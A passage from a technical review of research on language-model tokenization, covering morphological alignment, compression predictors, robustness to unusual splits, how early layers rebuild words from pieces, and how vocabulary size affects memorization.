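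Vemula and colleagues therefore repeated the test while controlling for the algorithm and the way the text was split beforehand. Alignment F1 then predicted performance only on the sentence-structure tasks (p = 0.033), where scores were about 1.3 points higher for each 0.1 increase in F1. This agrees with the Spanish and Uralic results, in which aligned cuts helped mostly with grammar. But the evidence is thin, because two of about a dozen such tests fell just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and chance alone produces a false positive about once in twenty tests. Vemula and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. The published abstract also reports a moderate correlation for text classification, but still ranks alignment behind the algorithm.

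The alignment scores can also penalize sensible cuts, as one of the preprint's examples shows. For a word meaning "to economic development", the reference marks only one boundary, before the ending for "to". Unigram cut there and also between "economic" and "development". The second cut is sensible, but it counts as an error and halves the precision. Splitting the text with Morfessor beforehand made alignment worse for this word, because the tokenizer then added a third cut inside the ending.

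### Why the Telugu gap looks too large

Surprisingly, plain BPE did no better than single characters in the table, with scores within half a point of each other at every vocabulary size. The character model should have been at a disadvantage because each training sequence held at most 128 tokens, or 128 characters for that model. A BPE vocabulary of 50,277 entries includes many common words as single tokens, so each sequence could cover several times as much text.

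On Telugu, BPE also scored 4.6 points worse than whole-word tokenization at the largest vocabulary size. This is surprising because Telugu endings combine into so many forms that a fixed list of words should miss most of them.

Vemula and colleagues don't explain why BPE tied with character-level tokenization or why Unigram did so well. The BPE and Unigram tokenizers may have treated spaces or Telugu vowel signs differently, in which case software settings would account for some of the gap. This is a guess, but a BPE tokenizer that works normally should beat character-level tokenization.

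The character models also give a rough idea of the noise. The Telugu script has only about a hundred characters, so the vocabulary limit should hardly affect these models, and the three are nearly repeats of one experiment. Yet their overall averages differ by 1.5 points and their text classification scores by 2.9. Morfessor improved BPE by about that much. The gap of 7 to 12 points between plain BPE and plain Unigram is far too large to be noise.

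The effect of vocabulary size is harder to assess because a larger vocabulary also makes the model larger. Each embedding in these models has 384 numbers, so a vocabulary of 8,192 entries adds 3.1 million parameters to the other 8.5 million, and one of 50,277 adds 19.3 million. Unigram gained 4 points from the smallest vocabulary to the largest, but the model also more than doubled in size. BPE lost 0.6 points with the same increase in parameters, so extra parameters don't help with every tokenizer.

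### The same algorithms in larger models

If BPE were generally as weak as it looks in Telugu, it should also do worse than other tokenizers in other languages. Land compared nine tokenizers in English, each with 32,768 learned tokens and the same preprocessing, and trained 20 models per tokenizer that differed only in their random starting point. The table below shows six of the nine. MinGram, Land's own design, splits text into as few tokens as possible and uses Unigram probabilities only to break ties. MinGram-PP is a variant that prunes its vocabulary more carefully. PathPiece and ConvexTok also minimize the number of tokens, but without using probabilities.

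| Tokenizer | Alignment score | Tokens needed, relative to Unigram | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Test average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinGram | 0.57 | −0.86% | 0.7123 | 0.2658 |
| MinGram-PP | 0.53 | −1.16% | 0.7125 | 0.2680 |
| Unigram | 0.98 | 0 | 0.7127 | 0.2625 |
| PathPiece | 0.34 | −1.18% | 0.7131 | 0.2643 |
| ConvexTok | 0.36 | −1.18% | 0.7132 | 0.2631 |
| BPE | 0.43 | +0.03% | 0.7138 | 0.2605 |

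The alignment score here is a statistical estimate of how reliably tokens correspond to grammatical features, so it isn't comparable with the boundary scores for Telugu. Unigram has by far the highest alignment score, but its models ranked third of these six in bits per byte and second to last on the test average. BPE ranked last on both, which agrees with the Telugu ranking, but its bits per byte were only 0.22 percent worse than the best.

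The algorithm seems to matter, since the tokenizers that use a Unigram probability in some form all did better in bits per byte than those that don't. But the effect is so small that Land needed 20 models per tokenizer to measure it reliably. The test average was noisier, and most tokenizers were statistically indistinguishable on it. The experiment covers one language, one vocabulary size and one small model design.

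In a second set of experiments, the ranking of the algorithms depends on the test. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer settings. The tokenizers trained for the study all had about 128,000 entries, so vocabulary size couldn't explain their differences. On BLiMP, which checks whether a model prefers a grammatical English sentence to an ungrammatical one, the five models with Unigram tokenizers scored 82.4 to 84.1 percent, among the highest results. But in bits per byte over 215 languages, most of them absent from the training text, these five did worse than all 19 models with plain BPE (2.666 to 2.687 against 2.618 to 2.657, where lower is better).

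### Alignment across languages

Another way to test alignment is to compare existing models. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor collected scores on seven tasks for five model families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 3, BLOOM and XGLM). They compared these scores with each tokenizer's alignment in each language, accounting for parameter count and the language's share of the training text.

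Models did slightly worse where the tokenizer aligned better. Alignment recall explained 2.4 percent of the variation in scores and precision 0.5 percent, which would correspond to correlations of about −0.15 and −0.07. One of the study's test statistics was negative, which shouldn't happen with that type of statistic, so the small size of the effect deserves more weight than the significance tests.

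The negative link between recall and performance probably doesn't mean that good alignment with morphemes hurts, because a tokenizer can raise its recall by cutting too often. One that splits "books" into five letters finds the true boundary before the "s" and gets a recall of 1, although three of its four cuts are wrong. Llama 2, which often cuts words this finely in languages with non-Latin scripts, had the highest average recall, 0.56, but a precision of only 0.13. The tokenizer and the model both tend to have had little training text in these languages, which lowers scores for reasons unrelated to morphemes. Controlling for each language's share of the training text should remove part of this effect, but the shares are estimates for three of the five families. Precision, which falls when a tokenizer makes excess cuts, has almost no link to performance.

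The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the tokenizer. It can show that a model does better in Catalan than in Armenian, but not how it would do in Armenian with a different tokenizer. Subject-verb agreement is the only task that covers all 70 languages, while two of the better-known tests cover 11 and 15. Agreement is the type of task where aligned cuts helped most in Spanish, so a strong general effect should have been easier to find there than on other tasks.

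*The Impact of Tokenization Algorithms on Hungarian Language Model Performance* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing languages by studying only Hungarian. It compares BPE, WordPiece, Unigram and a modified Unigram whose training started from morphological information, each at several vocabulary sizes. The study also tested BERT models on a Hungarian benchmark. BPE produced the most compact tokens and the best alignment, the opposite of the usual order, but models using the modified Unigram had the best overall results.

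But most differences between algorithms and between vocabulary sizes were small and not statistically significant, except on a test where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Osváth and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that tokenizer choice and vocabulary design are critical. Hungarian stacks endings on words much as Telugu does, so if Unigram had a general advantage as large as the one seen in Telugu, it should have been obvious in Hungarian too.

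*Morphemes Without Borders*, the study of Arabic tokenizers, compared alignment with a model's ability to form words. It found that good alignment was neither necessary nor sufficient for forming words correctly. Arabic is a hard case for any tokenizer of this type because its roots and vowels are interleaved.

### Compression and entropy

Researchers have also proposed two simpler predictors of a good tokenizer. Compression measures how few tokens a tokenizer needs for a given text. Fewer tokens let a model read more text in the same number of steps, which could help it learn. Entropy measures how evenly the tokenizer uses its vocabulary, on the theory that entries it rarely uses are wasted. A common version is called Rényi efficiency:

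efficiency = −log₂(Σ p(t)²) ÷ log₂|V|

Here p(t) is the share of a text's tokens that are token t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If four tokens each make up a quarter of the text, the sum of squares is 0.25 and the efficiency is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If one token makes up 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each, the sum is about 0.94 and the efficiency falls to 0.04.

In Telugu, Vemula and colleagues found no link between performance and either predictor. The correlation with the overall average was 0.135 for the number of tokens and −0.151 for a version of Rényi entropy that gives common tokens slightly more weight. Meister used larger models and more tokenizers and found strong links, but mostly to one type of result. The table gives rank correlations across 29 tokenizers, and asterisks mark the significant ones.

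| Property of the tokenizer | Bits per byte, 31 languages in the training text | BLiMP (English grammar) | MultiBLiMP (grammar in many languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi efficiency | −0.80* | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Compression | −0.51* | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Entropy | −0.49* | −0.22 | 0.25 |

Lower bits per byte are better, so the negative figures in the first column mean that tokenizers with high efficiency or compression produced models that predicted text better. None of the three properties significantly predicted accuracy on either grammar test, but with only 29 tokenizers, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

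The link to bits per byte doesn't hold for every language either. When Meister scored the models on all 215 languages, those whose tokenizers broke words into more pieces tended to score better. The likely reason is that a vocabulary specialized in a few languages cuts an unfamiliar language into single bytes or nearly so, and the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. A broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words in languages the model has learned, so the model makes confident wrong predictions, which are penalized more heavily.

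A tokenizer property can look like a cause when it mostly reflects the choice of algorithm. In these experiments, how a tokenizer divided long numbers had a correlation of −0.51 with scores on BLiMP, although numbers have little to do with English grammar. All five Unigram tokenizers divided numbers in the same way and scored low for it, and their models happened to be good at grammar, so the correlation came mostly from the difference between Unigram and BPE. Alignment may have looked like a cause in the Telugu study for the same reason, because it also differs between the algorithms.

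Even the better predictors can't identify the best tokenizer. Meister retrained five settings several times with different random starting points and found that bits per byte on the validation text had a standard deviation of about 0.0011. Among the 23 best models, 19 of the 22 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than that. A formula fitted to the tokenizers' properties predicted that Llama 3's tokenizer would rank first, but it ranked 21st. Such predictors can rule out a bad tokenizer before anyone trains a model on it, but choosing between good ones still requires training.

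### Fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models

Land and Meister trained new tokenizers so that they could vary one property at a time. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) instead compared 14 tokenizers already in use, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. They trained a model of about a billion parameters with each one, on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models had the same design and number of training steps, and tokens that appear in several vocabularies began with the same embedding.

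The main test measures robustness as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when easy questions are altered. The questions include completing "The capital of France is", and the alterations include typos, missing accents, different word forms and unusual lettering. The average loss was smallest, at 17 percent, for TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 entries, and largest, at 27 percent, for Mistral's Tekken tokenizer.

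Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order. ByT5, which reads single bytes and has a vocabulary of 259 entries, and XGLM, whose vocabulary is about a thousand times larger, both lost 22 percent on average. Changes to word forms, the alterations closest to morphology, caused a 24 percent loss in English but only 4 percent in the other four languages. That is surprising if badly cut endings are a major problem, since Turkish relies on endings far more than English does.

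The design isolates the effect of the tokenizer from the rest of the model, but not the effect of the algorithm, because the 14 tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, training text and preprocessing. For example, XGLM lost only 11 percent on text in decorative Unicode letters, compared with an average loss of 53 percent, because its preprocessing converts those letters to plain ones before the algorithm runs. Someone who compared only algorithms could have wrongly credited this result to XGLM's algorithm.

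Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that TokenMonster did well because it splits a word the same way whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. The TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the original questions, and in a multiple-choice test, a model that starts lower can lose less accuracy before it reaches chance.

Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which ranged from about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 to 471 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that this changed accuracy on the original questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26 percent on average, and one of 7 billion lost 22 percent.

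Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of their models already answered correctly, so the benchmark covers only very well-known facts. A model that misses the capital of France after a typo has learned the fact but fails to connect it with a name split into unfamiliar tokens.

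## The case that models rebuild words from whatever pieces they get

In the TokSuite experiments, the models kept most of their correct answers despite typos and odd lettering, which split words in ways they had rarely seen. One explanation is that a model's early layers combine the pieces of a word into one representation, a process called detokenization, and its later layers use that representation. If this works well, it shouldn't matter much where a tokenizer splits a word. That would also help explain why Land's English experiments found such small differences between tokenizers.

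### From pieces to a word

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, the 2023 Meta model that many of these experiments use, has 32. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. In each layer, attention first adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's state separately, drawing on what the model learned in training. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so information about a whole word can first come together at the word's last token.

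*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with "unhappiness", split into un + h + appiness. In the first few layers, attention gathers information from "un" and "h" into the hidden state of "appiness". Feed-forward networks then add a stored representation of "unhappiness", which gradually comes to dominate that hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues call the collection of stored words an inner lexicon, and it includes many words that have no token of their own.

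They first tested this on words that have their own token. They cut each word at random into two to five pieces, gave the pieces to the model, and checked at every layer which token's embedding was closest to the hidden state of the last piece. In Llama 2 7B, the closest match at layer 15 was the original word more than 80 percent of the time. For example, when "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", the hidden state of "ts" at that layer is usually closest to the embedding of "cats". When a typo caused the split, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40 percent of the time.

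Words that the tokenizer always splits have no whole-word embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's hidden state into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The model wrote out the whole word in 64 percent of cases when the state came from layers 5 to 7, even though it had never received such a state as input. It reproduced 77 percent of the words from at least one layer.

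Kaplan and colleagues also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It got 95 percent right with the names intact and 88 percent with them split in two. When the researchers deleted the feed-forward updates that matched the country's name, which occurred in only about 5 percent of layers, accuracy fell to 41 percent. Deleting the same number of random updates left it at 74 percent. The model apparently needed to rebuild the name to find the fact, and it usually could, though country names are more familiar than most names.

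Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of the same process in the information that hidden states lose. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The same drop appeared at the ends of split words in Wikipedia, but not at other kinds of tokens. Feucht and colleagues think the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole.

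They also used this erasure to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. About 45 percent of these were split words or names, but the list contained less than 2 percent of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were split words or names. Erasure therefore works better as evidence that some words get a joint representation than as a way to identify those words.

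### Two stages in the early layers

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this rebuilding to particular components. They split 8,933 English words, each a single token in Llama 2 7B, into two pieces and compared the hidden state of the last piece, near the end of the network, with that of the intact word. Some cuts worked much better than others. The similarity was 0.94 for "folder" split as fo + lder, but 0.51 for "food" split as fo + od. The model also rebuilt "advanced" well from ad + vanced but badly from advance + d, although the second cut keeps the stem whole. After advance + d, its next-token predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

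To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward network, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that share a piece. For example, "poor" (po + or) and "error" (err + or) share the second piece, but the model rebuilds only "poor" well. While the model processed err + or, they replaced the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) with the output from po + or. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final state 53 percent of the way toward the other word. In 6,254 pairs that share the first piece, replacing the attention output had almost no effect, but replacing the feed-forward output closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. In Llama 2 7B, most of this happens in the second of 32 layers.

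They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens mostly finish within one to five layers, while those with a learned embedding for each absolute position need five to ten. Longer words take more layers, but in Llama 2 7B even words split into six pieces were mostly complete by layer 6.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the second stage. When they scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that looking up a stored entry would produce a sudden step, so the network must be computing the word's representation continuously. But adding a retrieved representation at half strength could also give a halfway result, so the test doesn't seem decisive.

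A probe on a model's early layers can also predict whether the process will succeed. On layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, a probe distinguished well-rebuilt words from badly rebuilt ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. These figures cover only the best and worst fifths of the words, which are the easiest to tell apart. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

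### Whole questions in unfamiliar pieces

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do ordinary tasks, beyond rebuilding single words, when prompts are split into smaller pieces than usual. They used three instruction-tuned models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the text of every prompt the same but split it either at random into smaller tokens from the model's own vocabulary or into single characters. The table shows how much of their usual score the models kept on average across 20 tests, and their accuracy on WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions.

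| Model | Score kept, random cuts | Score kept, single characters | WikidataQA, normal cuts | WikidataQA, random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 78.6 | 66.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.2 | 44.4 |

The models that were more accurate with normal tokenization also kept more of their score when the tokenization changed. All three lost proportionally more on WikidataQA than on the average test, but Qwen lost only one point on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

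Models without instruction training did much worse at writing. When given prompts split into single characters, they produced phrases like "I aam glade tio hear", sometimes on the right subject. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models with and without this training both process the unusual tokens as misspellings, and that the models without it then imitate the misspellings. A bad answer from such a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to rebuild the words.

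Models handle random cuts less well in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages on six tasks. With random cuts, Llama 3.1 8B lost on average 24 percent of its score, Qwen3 8B 11 percent and Gemma 3 12B 10 percent. Losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces per word. Words may be harder to rebuild from many pieces, but such languages also tend to have less training text. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Telugu, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters.

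Some of the weakness comes from seeing each text split into tokens in only one way during training. Further training with varied splits reduced the losses, and doing this in English alone also helped in other languages.

### Negation without a token for "un-"

Negative affixes are a good test because they can reverse a word's meaning and tokenizers often fail to separate them. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, cuts "anticlinal" into antic + l + inal. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) took 2,089 words with negative affixes, such as "unintended" and "effortless", and asked three models whether each word contained negation. They repeated the test with a hyphen separating the affix, and again with invented words such as "dis-roagly".

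| Model | Words whose affix is its own token | Accuracy, normal spelling | Accuracy, hyphenated | Accuracy, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67 | 89.0 | 91.6 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 66 | 76.7 | 95.6 | 57.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 75 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 62.7 |

GPT-4 was the most accurate with normal spelling, although its tokenizer isolated fewer affixes than Flan-T5's. Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between whether a word was split correctly and whether the model answered correctly. Only 17 percent of GPT-4's errors involved ordinary negation, as in "immortal". Many of the others involved words whose affixes mean something more complicated than "not", such as "diverge" and "hypoglycemia".

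Hyphens helped all three models, especially Llama 2, which seems to work better when tokens break at the affix boundary. But a hyphen also shows where the affix ends, so it adds information as well as changing the tokens. DelBERT's input had the same problem.

The invented words are more relevant to rare names. The tokenizers isolated the affixes correctly, but the models recognized only 43 to 63 percent of the negative ones. They were nearly perfect on invented words with other affixes, such as "auto-roagly", which suggests that they tended to answer "no" when unsure. The test is partly unfair because most errors involved affixes like "re-" and "para-", whose meaning depends on the word they attach to, and an invented word has no established meaning. Still, an isolated affix was clearly less useful without a known word.

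### New words by analogy

Models can also use stored words to form new ones. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, turns adjectives into nouns. Three of the five authors had earlier used BERT to argue for aligned cuts.

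English nearly always adds "-ity" to adjectives in "-able" and "-ness" to those in "-ish", as in "availability" and "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two. Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings and compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simple programs fitted to its training text. One program learns rules, and the other stores examples and chooses the noun ending used by the most similar ones. The second program can also give frequent words more weight.

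Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on "-able" and "-ish". On "-ous", the example-based program agreed with GPT-J 70 percent of the time and the best rule-based one 66 percent. On "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 percent, not a significant difference. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule-based program predicted "-ity", while GPT-J and the frequency-weighted example-based program predicted "-ness". The training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times.

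Better evidence comes from real words. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training text than about those that occurred ten times or fewer, even for endings with almost no exceptions. A rule should apply equally to common and rare words. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the model uses analogy throughout. That goes somewhat beyond what a comparison with one rule-based program can show, but the effect of frequency is hard to explain without some memory of individual words.

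Unlike GPT-J, people seem to generalize from how many different words follow a pattern, not from how often each one occurs. They also rate rare words with recognizable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than other rare words. GPT-J didn't give such words a higher probability, which is a problem for the theory that models benefit from familiar morphemes much as human readers do. This difference also suggests that a model could misread an unfamiliar name because a few very common names that resemble it outweigh many rarer ones.

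### Do split words lower scores?

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, found that models do worse on text with awkwardly split words. They tested four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including factual questions, mathematics and programming. For every input, they calculated a penalty for its split words and checked whether the penalty was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. The version that worked best gives a word w the penalty

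penalty(w) = (weight ÷ k) × Σ (1 − P(tᵢ | preceding text))

k is the number of pieces, and P is the probability the model gives each piece tᵢ after the text before it. The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and 1 for other words, including names. Single-token words have no penalty. The difference was significant in up to 17 of the 28 pairings of model and task, depending on how the penalties within a text were combined.

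Rarity could explain much of this result. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, and models tend to give the pieces low probabilities, so the penalty is high for the words a model has learned least about. Length matters too, since the input's token count alone gave a significant difference in 12 of the 28 pairings. Pawar and colleagues don't control for word frequency, and they describe the link as a correlation and bad tokenization as a weak cause of errors.

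Asked which country contains the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, which is in Bulgaria, the four models answered Slovenia, Russia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. All four tokenizers split the name. Two of them also split "Helsinki", into Hels + ink + i and H + els + ink + i, but those models still placed it in Finland. Across all 2,879 geography questions, three models did worse when more words were split, while Llama 3 tended to do better.

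Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, object more directly that models rarely recover when a word is split badly into tokens. They asked open models with up to 30 billion parameters to replace bracketed words in news articles, more than 11,000 times. Sometimes a model wrote the same word in different tokens, such as "unbelievable" as un + bel + ievable instead of one token. Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and argue that the model treats the new tokens as a new word. When they blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits became rare and most models left fewer words unchanged.

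Their claim about repair comes from the phantom edits of one model, Gemma 3 4B. The output had as many pieces as the input in 78 percent of cases, more in 20 percent and fewer in only 2 percent. But these counts cover the tokens the model wrote, whereas detokenization happens in its hidden states. In 72 percent of the cases the word was a single token in both input and output, so there was nothing to repair. Many of these pairs differed only in whether the token included the space before the word. The brackets may have caused some of these differences, since a word directly after a bracket has no space before it and gains one when the model drops the bracket.

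### Names with nothing to rebuild

Most of the evidence for reassembly comes from words and names that the models knew well. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they excluded the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits. Feucht and colleagues tested names mainly in questions the model answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues did include words that are always split, and suggest that the 23 percent the model never reproduced may be missing from its inner lexicon.

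*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tests names more directly, by having a model write out a whole name from the hidden state of the name's last token. This worked for 65 percent of names but only 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so models evidently process many names as units. Recovery is much easier for "France", a single token, than for "Mandelbrot", cut as Mand + el + bro + t. The test measures something narrower than knowledge, since a model might know who Mandelbrot was without being able to write out his name from one hidden state.

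Detokenization can connect Hels + ink + i to what a model has learned about Helsinki because the city appears many times, in many contexts, in its training text. A name that appears five times may never have acquired its own representation. If the feed-forward layers retrieve stored words, they would then have nothing to retrieve, and if they compute a word's representation, they have had little training for this one. The model then has to rely on the rest of the sentence, the pieces, and better-known names with similar pieces.

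Giving a rare name its own token might not help much. To find out whether splitting itself does harm, researchers have to compare split and single-token names that occur equally often.

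## Whether longer tokens help a model memorize words

Most experiments on memorization suggest that models store a word better when it has its own token than when it is split, at least if the word occurs fairly often. Models fit their training data more closely when the tokens are longer, and they produce a string more readily when it is a single token. Neither result would be expected if a model could rebuild a word equally well from any pieces. Results for the rarest words are mixed, and most of the experiments don't measure what a model knows about the thing a word names.

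### Early evidence from small models

Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021), in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, trained small models on the same data with BPE vocabularies of different sizes and measured how much of the data each model memorized. The vocabularies were tiny by current standards. The smallest had 611 entries, enough for little more than single letters and common groups of letters, and the largest in most tests had 18,336.

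To measure how much a model can memorize, they randomly gave each of 367,388 pairs of English sentences one of two labels, so a model could beat chance only by remembering the pairs. A small encoder, a model that reads a whole text and here outputs only a label, fitted about 87 percent of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 entries and over 98 percent with 18,336. Two larger models also improved as the vocabulary grew. The one that predicts the next token rose from 94 to 100 percent, and the one that fills in hidden tokens rose from 97 to 100.

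A model can also generalize from real data, so for these data Kharitonov and colleagues used membership inference, which uses a model's loss on an example to guess whether the model trained on it. They trained models on half of the sentence pairs, this time with the true labels, and guessed that a pair came from that half if the model's loss on it was low. The guesses became more accurate as the vocabulary grew, for every type of model, so models with larger vocabularies retained more about individual pairs.

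Their third test comes closest to measuring knowledge of facts. They trained language models on about 14 million questions with answers, such as where the capital of Argentina is located, and then prompted them with 4 million of the same questions. The models reproduced more of the answers when the vocabulary was larger. But the prompts repeated the training questions word for word, so a model could answer correctly by memorizing the text without being able to use the fact in any other context.

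A larger vocabulary also adds embeddings, and a model with more parameters can memorize more. Kharitonov and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with shorter embeddings for larger vocabularies. In one set of models, each token's embedding had 4,400 numbers with the smallest vocabulary and 260 with the largest, which kept the total at about 18 million parameters. Larger vocabularies still led to more memorization.

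In these experiments, greater memorization did not reduce generalization. On sentence pairs outside the training half, accuracy stayed above 78 percent, and for both language models it rose over parts of the range. English–Dutch translation models gave a similar result. The one with the most merges scored highest for translation quality, and its training sentences were easier to recognize, even though it made only 65 passes over the data, compared with 100 for the model with the fewest merges.

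### Is it the length of the sequence?

Adding BPE merges removes repetition from the text, gives the model more distinct tokens by which to tell examples apart, and shortens every sequence. Kharitonov and colleagues suspected that the shorter sequences explained the effect on memorization, and they tried to rule out the other two explanations.

To test whether the effect depends on repetition in the text, they listed every possible string of zeros and ones of a fixed length, gave each string a random label and applied BPE. The full set of such strings contains no pattern to compress, yet the models still fitted more labels as the vocabulary grew. To test whether a larger vocabulary is enough by itself, they returned to the sentence pairs and split each token in a small vocabulary into copies, for example by randomly replacing each "cat" with "cat1" or "cat2". This doubles the vocabulary without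 shortening the sequences. Accuracy on the random labels fell sharply at first and recovered only after the vocabulary had grown much larger, whereas with BPE it rose at every step.

The copying test could hide a benefit from having more tokens. A model with "cat1" and "cat2" has half as many examples of each and has to learn that they mean the same thing, a handicap that BPE doesn't impose.

After ruling out other explanations, Kharitonov and colleagues proposed that shorter sequences are easier to memorize because attention has fewer tokens to combine, so the model relies more on its feed-forward layers, which memorize well. In line with this, they found that a model with the same vocabulary but more attention heads, which are units that combine tokens in parallel, memorized more random strings.

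Later research suggests that the models with small vocabularies had more than enough capacity to store the labels. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 1.8-million-parameter encoder in Kharitonov and colleagues' controlled comparison could hold roughly 6 million bits. The random labels take one bit each, about 370,000 bits in total. The encoder probably had trouble learning the labels from long sequences rather than storing them, which is compatible with the idea that attention was the obstacle.

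Morris and colleagues also varied sequence length directly and found that it barely changed the amount stored. When they trained a model of about 0.7 million parameters on 4,096 random sequences, it stored 2.29 million bits with 64 tokens per sequence, 2.36 million with 128 and 2.44 million with 256. The small increases match the few parameters that the longer sequences added. A larger vocabulary raised the total from 1.49 million bits with 128 entries to 3.13 million with 4,096, but the larger embeddings also more than doubled the number of parameters. The model stored between 3.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter throughout.

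The two studies don't contradict each other, because reciting random sequences is a different task from attaching a label to a sentence. Longer tokens don't seem to increase how much a model can memorize, but they may make it easier to learn an association between a text and something else. A fact about a named person is one such association. But all of these experiments changed the tokens for the whole text at once, so they can't show what happens to a word when only that word gains a token.

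### Strings on either side of the cutoff

Lesci and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate that effect. They define tokenization bias as the effect of a tokenizer's property on a model's ability to predict a string of characters. The property they study is whether the string has its own vocabulary entry.

A perfect model would have no such bias. A tokenizer cuts each string in exactly one way, so the true probability of the string is also the true probability of its token sequence. In the earlier example, "walked" had a probability of 0.01 whether it was a single token or "walk" (0.02) followed by "ed" (0.5). Any difference caused by a change of vocabulary must therefore come from what the model has failed to learn. By contrast, an untrained model that gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would assign 1 in 32,000 to a one-token string and 1 in 32,000² to a two-token string,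 a gap of 10.4 nats.

Lesci and colleagues measured the bias by comparing strings just inside and just outside one vocabulary, using a method from economics called regression discontinuity. Comparing two models that differ in one vocabulary entry would also measure it, but would require training a new model for every string.

BPE adds entries to its vocabulary one at a time, so the researchers ran it to 320,000 entries and then cut the list at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000. This told them which strings would have been added next. The strings ranked 31,990 and 32,010 occur about equally often and are otherwise similar, but only the first has a token in the vocabulary of 32,000. If having a token made no difference, the average log-probability that a model gives to strings would change smoothly with rank, so a sudden jump at the cutoff measures the effect of the token.

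They fitted this equation to strings in a window of 5,000 ranks around the cutoff:

average log-probability = α + β × (rank ÷ 1,000) + ψ × W + error

W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope β measures the gradual decline with rank, and ψ is the jump, which is the tokenization bias in nats. The log-probability of a string without its own token is the sum of its pieces' log-probabilities. Lesci and colleagues left out any string contained in a longer vocabulary entry, and they checked that the estimate was stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side.

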